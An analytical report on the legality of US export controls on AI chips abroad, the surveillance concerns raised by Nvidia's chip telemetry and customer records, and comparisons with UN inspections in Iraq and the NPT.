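Reagan lifted the ban in November, after talks with the allies about a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc. The United States never conceded the legal argument. The *Sensor* ruling was a quick decision by a lower court and binds nobody outside the Netherlands. It also concerned goods that did not come from the United States, so it does not settle what the United States may do about goods of US origin. But the dispute shows that wealthy US allies have raised this objection too. The Community's protest was far more explicit about the law than anything the five listed governments said in November 2026.

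### Conditions that the buyer accepts

US jurisdiction is easiest to defend when the buyer has signed a license condition. Suppose BIS lets Nvidia send 1,000 H200s to a company in São Paulo, which promises not to rent them to certain customers. The United States may tell Nvidia whom to supply and on what terms because Nvidia is an American company, even if the chips go straight from Taiwan to Brazil. If the buyer breaks its promise, BIS can decide in Washington to refuse it further chips.

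The Community's complaint about private contracts is weaker here. In 1982 the United States used existing promises to impose a new policy on deals already made, whereas the São Paulo company knows the condition before it buys. Agreeing to the condition still does not release the company from Brazilian law. If a condition required records that Brazilian privacy law protected, the company would have to refuse or find another way to comply.

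### Resale by a foreign owner

Suppose the São Paulo company sells its servers to a firm in Rio de Janeiro. Neither company is American and the servers stay in Brazil, yet since November such a sale has needed a license from BIS, because the United States claims that its jurisdiction over a chip continues after the chip is exported and resold.

Other governments also try to control where their exports end up. Many that export arms make buyers promise not to pass them on. Since March 2024, the European Union has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to prohibit reexport to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most countries. The European rule puts the legal duty on the European seller, whereas the American rule makes the foreign owner directly liable, including a later owner who never signed anything.

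The United States has a decent argument that it is protecting its security if the servers are going to a Chinese weapons laboratory. That argument is much weaker for a sale between two ordinary Brazilian companies, though BIS can answer that it does not know which kind of sale it is until someone applies for a license.

### Chips that foreigners make with American technology

The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it covers goods with no American parts. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* quotes the definition of a direct product as the "immediate product" of a technology or software. The rule also covers the output of factories whose essential equipment is such a product, and practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines. For example, a chip designed by a Singapore company and made in a Taiwanese factory is subject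 to US rules if it is powerful enough to be on the control list and the factory used the specified American software or machines.

Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls even this basic version "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". In December 2024 BIS extended the idea to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and told exporters to presume that all foreign chipmaking machines do. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the machines and had their own controls. The exemption removed a dispute with two allies but did not settle whether the rule exceeds US jurisdiction.

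None of the four grounds fits the Singapore chip well. Its designer and maker are both foreign, so the Community's argument that technology has no nationality applies directly. Few governments have protested formally. Their silence can in time help turn a claim into accepted practice, but it is poor evidence of agreement when they need American supplies.

The US has an easier case for jurisdiction over Nvidia's chips, since an American company designs and sells them. The November rule keeps the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for AI chips, according to A&O Shearman. It also removes the usual allowance for foreign products with little US-controlled content when the owner knows a covered data center will use them.

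### Inspection visits

An inspection is lawful if the host country agrees to it. The company's permission alone is probably not enough, because the law protects the host country's authority over its territory as well as the company's property. Switzerland, for example, makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without authorization.

BIS does not claim a right to inspect sites abroad without consent, but a refusal can lead to trade restrictions on the company involved. Under a policy of October 2022, if a host government delays a check for 60 days, BIS can begin the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. A government that allows a check to protect its companies has still legally consented. India's opposition walked out of parliament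 over US inspections in 2009, but inspections raise fewer legal problems than license requirements for foreign owners.

### The data center that already owns its chips

The November rule is hardest to defend when it applies to chips already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s from a Taiwanese server maker in 2024, when BIS required no license for such a sale and set no conditions on renting out the chips. The company now wants to rent 1,000 of them, enough to exceed the rule's threshold, to a company in Hangzhou. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, although the chips stay in the same racks and have the same owner.

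Territory and nationality give the United States no basis for regulating this rental, so its jurisdiction must rest on the effects principle or the protective principle. BIS cites the danger that foreign companies will use large amounts of computing power to speed up work on weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or upset the military balance. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that rented computing power could increase China's supply by at least 60% in 2026.

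The license requirement for renting chips abroad depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it rents, with only a narrow exception for recommender systems. It treats a Hangzhou company that trains translation software the same as one that designs missiles. The rule does not cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them (National Law Review, 2026). The Hangzhou company could therefore rent the same 1,000 chips in Virginia without triggering the requirement. BIS may find it easier to monitor a data center at home, but this gap makes it hard to argue that the rental itself threatens American security.

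The strength of the objection also depends on how BIS can respond to a violation. It cannot send officers to Johor to shut down a data center. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an existing data center that fails to get its license within 90 days faces "future export restrictions". If this means only that BIS will stop further deliveries, the United States is acting within its right to decide whom it supplies. The objection is strong if BIS fines the Malaysian company for a lawful rental in Malaysia, or prosecutes its director when he changes planes in Los Angeles.

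### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS also needs authority from Congress, and for years it read its own rules as not covering rented computing. In January 2009 it advised that its rules did not apply to the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says BIS also advised that year that letting customers use software online is not an export if they do not download it. The firm adds that the opinions answered questions about particular facts and were never meant as a complete set of rules.

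The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. Its supporters plainly thought BIS lacked this power. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license". In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill would let the Commerce Department require a license when a Chinese firm rents advanced chips in an overseas data center. BIS now requires a license for such rentals even without the bill.

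The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act* also held that BIS was "not authorized" to act when foreigners use the technology remotely. WilmerHale says BIS itself had lobbied for the bill.

There are arguments that BIS is acting within its jurisdiction. What politicians say about a bill that has not passed is weak evidence of what an older law means, and some may only have wanted to remove doubt. BIS can argue that it is regulating hardware, since a license for chips bound for a data center is an ordinary export license, and its regulations have long treated a change in an item's use as a transfer. Its earlier position was also not absolute. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes earlier BIS guidance under which "catch-all" controls, which apply when a company knows of certain dangerous uses, could already require a license.

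This argument works for the next shipment of chips but much less well for chips already installed, where only the customer changes. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

A court may not settle the question soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review of agency decisions. The question may reach a court only when BIS penalizes someone. Congress could act sooner. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a revised AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips, and that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. Passing such a law would largely end the domestic dispute, but an act of Congress has no more authority in Malaysia than a BIS regulation does.

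### The claim that the ban dates back to 2023

BIS says that its 2023 rule already required a license if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a foreign data center's computing power. It bases this on the rule's coverage of exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to the preamble quoted by Holland & Knight, this wording was never limited to cases where the Chinese company received the chips.

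BIS's own statements in 2023 make it hard to believe that its rules already imposed a general ban on China's use of rented computing. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, written eighteen months before the new rule, quotes a passage in which BIS was "concerned" that China might use rented computing to undermine the controls, and said it was still considering "a regulatory response". National Law Review adds that the 2023 rule did not expressly extend "for an entity" to computing power sold as a service.

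A narrower version is plausible. If a Chinese company ordered the servers through a Malaysian front company and took all their computing power, the exporter did ship them "for" the Chinese company in an ordinary sense. This reading is much less plausible if an operator bought chips for several customers and later found that one Chinese tenant was using 55% of them. BIS could reasonably treat that operator's conduct as a reason for caution about future sales, but punishing the operator would raise a serious problem of fair notice.

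### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

In December 2022, China opened a World Trade Organization (WTO) case, DS615, against the chip controls that BIS had issued that October. WTO rules generally forbid members from banning exports or restricting them through licenses, and require each member to treat all others alike. Under those rules alone, China would have a good case.

The obstacle to a WTO challenge is the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include action on trade that supplies a military establishment and action taken during an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have rejected that view since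 2019, when a panel in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian transit trade held that it could check whether an emergency existed. Three days before China filed DS615, its complaint about US chip export controls, another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

China could win its argument at the WTO and still get no remedy, because the United States could appeal and leave the case unresolved, as it did with the metal tariffs. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. China's complaint, DS615, appears to have got no further than consultations. It also predates the rule on renting, which mainly raises questions about services. Those questions depend largely on which services each member has promised to open to foreigners, and a similar security exception applies.

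### Blocking statutes

Some governments forbid their companies to obey certain foreign laws. Britain used a 1980 act this way in the pipeline dispute. The European Union adopted a blocking statute in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it in 2018 when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. Large European companies left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the United States. The statute covers only the American laws it lists, which do not include the export controls on chips. The United States also has such a law, which since 1977 has barred American companies from joining the Arab League's boycott of Israel.

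China has threatened to use such rules over chips. When BIS warned companies in May 2025 against using Huawei's Ascend processors, the commerce ministry said the warning violated international law. It added that anyone who helped carry it out could be breaking Chinese law, according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. The ministry had a strong point, at least about foreign companies using Chinese-designed chips, since the chips' connection to the US was the American technology that Huawei had probably used to make them.

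A blocking statute would help a Malaysian operator very little. France could order Dresser's subsidiary to ship compressors because the compressors were in France, but Malaysia cannot order Nvidia to deliver chips. If Malaysia forbade operators to disclose their customers, suppliers would have to stop selling chips to those operators. Singapore avoids this problem by declining to enforce foreign export controls while advising companies to comply with them.

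### Legal and political objections

The jurisdictional objection is legally strongest when the United States claims the power to punish a foreign owner for using or selling chips it bought with no conditions on their use or resale. It is also strong for foreign-designed chips whose only link to the United States is that they were made using US technology. An operator has a much weaker legal complaint if it accepted a condition when it bought the chips, or if BIS only blocks future sales to it.

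China's objection that Washington wants to slow its development is mainly political, because a selfish motive does not make a refusal to sell unlawful outside trade agreements. Juliana Antonelli's complaint that a foreign power now has a say in what Brazil builds is accurate, but it is also political. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that even a full American trade embargo against Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although it did violate a treaty between the two countries.

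BIS's threat to penalize countries whose governments tolerate evasion of the rule is closer to being unlawful, because it pressures a government over how it uses its own police and courts. Under the Nicaragua judgment, the threat would probably still be lawful if the penalty were only a refusal to sell chips. Import restrictions, which BIS also lists as a possible consequence, could violate US trade agreements. A country such as Brazil could challenge them at the WTO, where the US would invoke the same security exception as it would against China.

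## Is the monitoring a form of surveillance?

A country could accept that the United States may attach conditions to American chips and still not want American officials to know how its own ministries use them. All monitoring collects information, but critics call it surveillance when the information serves a purpose the buyer didn't agree to, usually without the buyer's knowledge. China accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*), but the accusation came without published evidence. The information that companies and officials collect openly is easier to examine.

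### What each channel collects

Location verification yields the least: which chip replied to a signal, and its position to within a few hundred kilometres.

Telemetry, the readings that a machine sends about its own condition, is much more detailed. According to Nvidia's documentation (2026), the program behind its Fleet Intelligence service records each chip's power draw, workload, temperature, clock speed and memory. It also records data on the server's disks and network traffic, the fast links between servers, and "containers", the packages in which programs run. Tom's Hardware adds that it detects even short spikes in power. According to Nvidia's list of the data, the program sends facts about a machine, such as its identification number, once or when they change, and sends readings continually.

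Nvidia explained in May 2026 that an operator can group its machines by site on Nvidia's portal. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the portal also shows the operator a single machine's software versions, the result of an integrity check, and graphs of use, temperature and power.

None of these readings includes the data the chips are processing. The item on containers is the vaguest, since it could mean either a check that the container software is working or a list of program names, which can reveal a project. Nvidia has published the monitoring software's source code, so an operator with good engineers can find out which it is.

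Customer records reveal the most about people and companies. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) demands that data centers, as well as chip exporters, conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers. Under the January policy on China, BIS receives some remote users' names directly (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia also collects or relies on such information for its own purposes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia has warned specialist cloud firms to limit Chinese clients to 49%. Checking that limit requires knowing who the clients are.

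| Channel | What it collects | Who holds it first | What the US government receives | What a skilled analyst could infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location signals | The chip's identity and its reply times | Whoever runs the timing servers, probably Nvidia | Identity and location, when BIS audits | The chip's rough position and, over time, any move to another region |
| Chip telemetry | Use, power, temperature, memory, network traffic, software versions | Nvidia, on its own cloud | No routine delivery that Nvidia has announced; BIS could ask for it | The size and timing of jobs, and whether the chips are training a model or running one |
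| Customer and ownership records | Customers' identities, headquarters, owners and parent companies | The data center, then the exporter | Records on request; for China, some users' names with the application | Who is building AI, on what scale and with which partners |
| Reports on exempt shipments | Parties and their parents, destination, further users, product, TPP, quantity, date | The exporter | The whole report, every month | A running total of what American companies install in the five listed countries |
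| Site visits | Serial numbers, a count of machines, documents, whatever the visitor sees | A BIS officer, or Nvidia on its own visits | The officer's report | Whether the chips exist, and how the operator powers, cools and guards them |

Individual licenses can require more. The November 2025 approvals of chip sales to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Other governments can learn little from that phrase about what the two companies must report.

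Nvidia has also changed how it describes Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025, when the service was optional, Nvidia presented it as a way to keep machines running well. Nvidia's release of 30 November 2026, which made the service compulsory for foreign specialist cloud firms, says it lets customers verify "the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The service already covers more than 100,000 chips, and it may soon be hard to refuse elsewhere too. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia said his firm would gladly promise to install it if that helped to get licenses approved.

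### A ministry that rents 2,000 chips

Suppose Malaysia's health ministry rents 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian cloud company in Johor to train a medical model on hospital records. The chips fill about 250 servers, and the company has to run Fleet Intelligence on them.

The location signals show that 2,000 chips are in or near Johor, but nothing about the ministry. The timing is too imprecise to rule out that the chips are in Singapore.

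The telemetry discloses what the chips do but not for whom. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, with brief pauses in which they all save their progress. A finished model that doctors use is busy in the morning and quiet at night. If the readings showed 30 days of steady work at 40% of the chips' top speed, an analyst could estimate the size of the training run:

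2,000 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fifth of the amount (10²⁵) above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. The analyst would know roughly how ambitious the ministry's project was, and when it finished.

Such readings can sometimes also reveal the type of model. In 2022, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published records of several thousand jobs run on its computers, and fairly simple software could often identify a model's design from how the chips behaved. But those records included several readings a second from each chip, and a program that reported once a minute would reveal much less. Neither kind of record would contain a patient's name.

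The data center's customer records name the ministry, but those records may not leave the data center. The November rule concerns owners from embargoed countries, and the ministry has none, so the data center might satisfy its chip supplier by describing its checks and confirming that this customer passed. A cautious supplier may still want the full customer list, and BIS could then ask the supplier for it.

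Because the cloud company is Malaysian, it needs a license, and there is no report on an exempt shipment. If it were American, its supplier would have to list any further users in the monthly report, and the ministry could appear there only if it had already signed up when the chips arrived. An inspector who visits the building would count the servers and might see the ministry's name on a contract, but would not see any hospital records.

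Someone can learn what the ministry did only by combining the telemetry with customer records that show which servers the ministry rents. The data center operator has those records. Nvidia doesn't need them, but the portal lets operators create groups of machines, and an operator that named a group "Ministry of Health" would reveal to Nvidia which machines the ministry rents. Nvidia could then see that the ministry trained a fairly large model in March and has been running it since. That disclosure might slightly embarrass a health ministry, but a foreign intelligence service would very much want the same information about a defense ministry.

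### Intelligence agencies and chip enforcement

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that the Commerce Department lead a new effort with intelligence officials to enforce chip export controls around the world. They would watch for countries and regions through which smugglers might divert chips. BIS could use the results to carry out more end-use checks, especially where it has no officer.

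In this part of the plan, intelligence mainly goes to BIS so that it knows where to look. The plan does not say that BIS should give customer records to intelligence agencies in return. Another part, however, tells the government to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may matter for national security, and the bodies involved include the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An analyst with that task would want to know who is renting thousands of chips in Johor.

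A month later, Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they suspected would end up in China. People in the server trade also described trackers hidden in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers and, in one case from 2024, inside the servers themselves. The authorities did not confirm the story, but according to a court document in a smuggling case that August, one suspect had told another to check servers for trackers.

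Hiding a tracker in a suspicious shipment is ordinary police work, and US customs officers did it with a controlled export in 1985. Officers sometimes get a judge's warrant and sometimes only their own agency's approval. The tracker gives only the shipment's location, but a buyer who has done nothing wrong could receive a server with a US government device in it and never be told. Nvidia says it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. Even if that is true, officials can add one after the product has left the factory.

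Nvidia has since brought its compliance work closer to the intelligence agencies. The release of 30 November 2026 announced a vice president for "Global Intelligence/National Security", who reports to the chief executive and leads a team with "deep experience from prior government positions". The team will engage with people in the intelligence and national security community and carry out a "national security risk evaluation of products, services and customers" (quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*).

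Neither task requires Nvidia to hand over telemetry. Nvidia has been accused of letting its chips reach China, so it has an obvious reason to hire people who can recognize a front company. But the team will assess the same customers whose machines report to Nvidia's cloud, and its work will include talking to American intelligence officials. Unless Nvidia denies the team access to Fleet Intelligence, a foreign ministry can only trust the company not to share the data.

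Foreign governments may not want to rely on that because of older cases. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines with weaknesses its owners could exploit. Its customers included India, Pakistan and several governments in Southeast Asia and Latin America, as the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment and added its own devices before sending them on. These cases are evidence of what American agencies have been willing to do with exported equipment, though not evidence about Nvidia, which is a much larger company with a great deal to lose.

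### What American law can compel

BIS can get most of these records without going to court. Its regulations require companies to keep export records for five years and produce them on request, and it can issue subpoenas. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also help review license applications, so a customer list attached to one may reach the Pentagon in the normal course of business. The Export Control Reform Act keeps such information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This protects a data center's information from its competitors but does little to keep it from other American agencies.

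Intelligence agencies have had a stronger power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them order American communications and cloud companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets, which numbered about 290,000 in 2024 by the government's count. In April 2024 Congress renewed the power for two years and extended it to many more companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The New York Times reported that the extension followed a ruling by the court that a data center was not covered.

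Nvidia hosts its customers' telemetry on its own cloud, so an agency could argue that Nvidia is such a company. A chip's temperature is less clearly a communication. The power applies much more clearly to an ordinary American cloud provider, which stores its customers' messages and files. In criminal investigations, the 2018 CLOUD Act requires American providers to hand over data they control, even if it is on a server in Malaysia. Investigators normally need a judge's warrant for the contents of a message, but not for basic records about the customer.

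The limits that protect foreigners are fairly weak. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not protect a Mexican citizen whose homes in Mexico American agents had searched. President Biden's executive order of October 2022 added some protection by requiring signals intelligence, which includes intercepting communications, to be necessary and proportionate. It also prohibited intelligence agencies from taking foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. But it permitted them to assess the capabilities of foreign governments, which could easily include a ministry's AI project. Foreigners could complain to a special review court only if the attorney general had designated their country, and the designated countries were European. Any president can revoke the order without Congress's approval.

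The order also mostly does not apply to customer records, because it covers signals intelligence and nobody intercepts anything when a supplier gives BIS a list of a data center's customers. A criminal law does prohibit federal employees from disclosing confidential business information without authority, including foreign companies' secrets, but passing a file to an intelligence agency for official reasons is unlikely to break it.

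A government could avoid some of this monitoring by buying Chinese chips and cloud services. It would then have to consider China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) is the case that critics of foreign inspections can most fairly cite. The Security Council set it up in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments supplied much of its intelligence and most of its inspectors, who stayed on their own governments' payrolls. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Iraq hid weapons programs and lied about them, so from the mid-1990s the inspectors also listened in on Iraqi communications to find out who was hiding what.

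Iraq had long called the UNSCOM inspectors spies, and most Western governments treated this as an excuse. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to gather intelligence for itself. UNSCOM had cameras at suspected weapons sites that sent pictures to Baghdad by radio. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians who helped install this system had hidden antennas in it and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

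Unnamed officials confirmed to the New York Times in January that American spies had worked undercover on inspection teams. On the record, the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said only that the United States had helped the inspectors do their job, and denied that it had used them to undermine the Iraqi government. Richard Butler, who then led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States had tried to use the inspections for its own purposes, including to learn where Saddam Hussein was.

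The same Iraqi security organizations hid the weapons and guarded Saddam, which was part of the trouble. What an inspector learned about how they worked was useful for both disarmament and an air strike. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, their targets included those organizations. The inspectors had left just before the bombing. Iraq did not let them back, and there were no UN weapons inspections there for almost four years.

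In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue, and they could not take instructions from their own governments. Hans Blix, who led it, also insisted that governments could suggest places to search, through a single officer, but would get no private reports in return. This separation from American intelligence did not make UNMOVIC any worse at its job. It returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections before the war of March 2003, and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its programs. The American teams that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles either.

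Counting chips in a rented building is far less intrusive than searching a defeated country's military bases, but the chip system gives foreigners less protection in one way. UNSCOM worked for the Security Council, so the hidden antennas were an abuse of its mandate, and reports of them caused a scandal that helped end UNSCOM. BIS works for the US government, so if it gave a customer list to the CIA, it would be sharing information with another agency of its own government.

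### What the combined records add

Supporters of location verification reply, correctly, that knowing a chip's position to within hundreds of kilometres is almost useless to a spy. Most large data centers are visible from orbit, and their owners advertise them. Nvidia already knows roughly what it has sold and to whom, customs statistics show what a country imports, and anyone can buy satellite pictures of the cooling equipment on the roof. The American government could therefore make a decent estimate of Malaysia's computing power without any signals from the chips.

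Without telemetry and customer records, the US government would find it harder to learn who is using the chips, and for how long and how intensively, than to learn where they are, so the reply about location does not apply to those records. A single data center's records would matter little, but records from most of the large data centers outside China and the United States would give the US government information no other government would have about which ministries and companies are training big models, whose projects have stalled, and which customers depend on Chinese partners.

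There is no public evidence that an intelligence agency has obtained Fleet Intelligence data or a data center's customer list through BIS, or that anyone has used either against a customer. Journalists have reported hidden trackers in some suspicious shipments, citing unnamed but apparently well-placed people. The claim that US monitoring is already a spying operation is therefore unproven. For the telemetry, it is partly testable, because outsiders can read the program's code and watch what it sends, but they cannot check what happens to the readings after they reach Nvidia's cloud.

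The claim that the system would permit spying is much stronger. BIS may ask for the records, and although the law keeps them from the public, it doesn't stop other agencies from getting them. An Indian or Brazilian official can object on these grounds without showing that anyone in Washington has done anything wrong. Some technical designs would reveal less, but Fleet Intelligence sends far more than a chip's location.

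A ministry worried mainly about American intelligence may face a larger risk from renting chips from an American cloud company than from the monitoring. If the ministry rents from a Malaysian company, Nvidia may see how hard the chips are working. If it rents from an American cloud company, that company may also store the ministry's files, and US authorities can use the law to read them unless the ministry encrypts them and keeps the keys to itself. Yet the November rule's exemption makes it easier to rent from the American company.

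## Is the monitoring discriminatory? The comparison with the NPT

Because American cloud companies are exempt, critics also complain that the United States sets one rule for itself and different ones for everyone else. They often compare the chip rules with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose inequality governments have argued about for almost sixty years. The NPT treats states unequally in at least four ways, and the American rules resemble it much more closely in some of these ways than in others.

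### The treaty's two classes of states

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Article IX (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. China had tested its first bomb 26 months before the cut-off. India first tested one in May 1974, more than seven years after the cut-off, so it can never qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under this definition.

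The five nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All the other parties promise in Article II not to make or acquire such weapons. Article III requires only these other parties to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that nuclear material is not used for weapons. Brazil, for example, must account for the uranium in every civilian plant, but the treaty does not require this of the United States.

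The other parties got two promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and commits those with the technology to help the rest, with due consideration for developing countries. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. The five still have roughly 12,000 warheads between them, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

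These terms are nearly impossible to change. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's board of governors. The treaty originally had a 25-year term, but in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India helped negotiate the treaty as one of eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. In 1965 it called for a non-discriminatory treaty, under which the nuclear powers would stop making weapons and the others would promise not to start. The UN General Assembly asked that year for "an acceptable balance" of obligations between the two groups. In 1967 India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, told the committee that countries without the bomb could tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons, but not an "atomic apartheid" in their peaceful development. In 1968 India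 decided not to sign.

The best-known version of the charge that the NPT is discriminatory came from Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, a few months after India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. His *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five recognized nuclear powers more secure. Singh pointed out that many countries without nuclear weapons relied on American ones for protection, which left only Africa and southern Asia outside. He objected that the treaty's extension in 1995 had made the five powers' arsenals legitimate forever. He also accused China of violating the treaty by helping Pakistan build nuclear weapons, and complained that nuclear powers faced no penalty for such conduct.

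Singh proposed either disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone, but India had just chosen to arm. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian denied that any principle explained the tests, arguing that India was safer than it had been ten years earlier and had long called nuclear deterrence abhorrent. This is a good reply to Singh's account of India's motives, but it doesn't refute his description of the treaty, which does divide states as he said.

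### Suppliers' rules and Brazil's refusal

India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and agreed on common conditions of sale. The group now has 48 members, who decide by consensus and in private. Since 1992 they have generally sold reactors and fuel only to the five nuclear-weapon states and to countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards.

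The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 mostly developing members, has complained for decades of "undue restrictions" on nuclear exports. Its members argue that they gave up nuclear weapons partly in return for technology, and that a group of supplier countries then added conditions without the buyers' input. Supplier governments answer that the right in Article IV depends on keeping the promise not to build weapons, so they may refuse to sell to a country they suspect of breaking it. The treaty's wording partly supports both sides, since it promises the "fullest possible exchange" but does not oblige any particular country to sell a particular reactor.

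The NSG later admitted some of its critics, including Brazil in 1996. Brazil did not join the NPT until 1998, and it has refused to sign the Additional Protocol. The IAEA introduced this voluntary agreement in 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons program from its inspectors. The protocol, which is in force in more than 140 states, gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared sites. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy ruled out further obligations until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarming.

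Brazil already admits inspectors from the IAEA and from an agency it runs jointly with Argentina, but it objects to accepting more duties while the five nuclear-weapon states put off theirs. It has also limited inspections for commercial reasons. In 2004 it screened the uranium centrifuges at its Resende plant from IAEA inspectors to protect the design, and the two sides agreed on a way to check the plant without a full view of the machines. Data center operators who do not want to name their customers make much the same argument.

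In 2011 the suppliers made the Additional Protocol a condition for selling enrichment technology, but they agreed to accept the joint Brazilian and Argentine agency in its place for the time being. Brazil could get this concession because the group needed its consent. Malaysia has no comparable leverage over a BIS regulation.

### India's exemption of 2008

The suppliers made their biggest exception for India, the country whose test had led them to organise. In September 2008, after a long American campaign, they agreed to sell India nuclear fuel and reactors although it had never signed the NPT and kept part of its nuclear program outside safeguards. In return, India placed 14 reactors of its choice, out of 22, under IAEA safeguards, continued its voluntary halt to testing and promised to follow the group's export guidelines.

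Critics see the US-India civil nuclear deal as proof that a country's status depends on which countries it is friendly with. States that had agreed to go without nuclear weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology saw India get that technology while keeping its weapons. Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them. American officials said openly that they wanted a stronger India as a counterweight to China.

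Friendship with Washington was not enough to win an exemption, however. Israel, an even closer American partner, is also outside the treaty and has no such exemption. India's supporters could also point out that it had not sold weapons technology to other countries, as Pakistan's chief centrifuge expert had. The United States also had to persuade all 44 other members of the group to approve the exemption, and several held out until the last days. China and some other members still block India from joining the group.

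### Why most states accepted an unequal treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The NPT is not the only reason, since bombs are expensive and many countries preferred to rely on an ally. But a state that gave up the option of building a bomb benefited even if the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty never disarmed, because its neighbours gave up the option too and inspectors checked on them.

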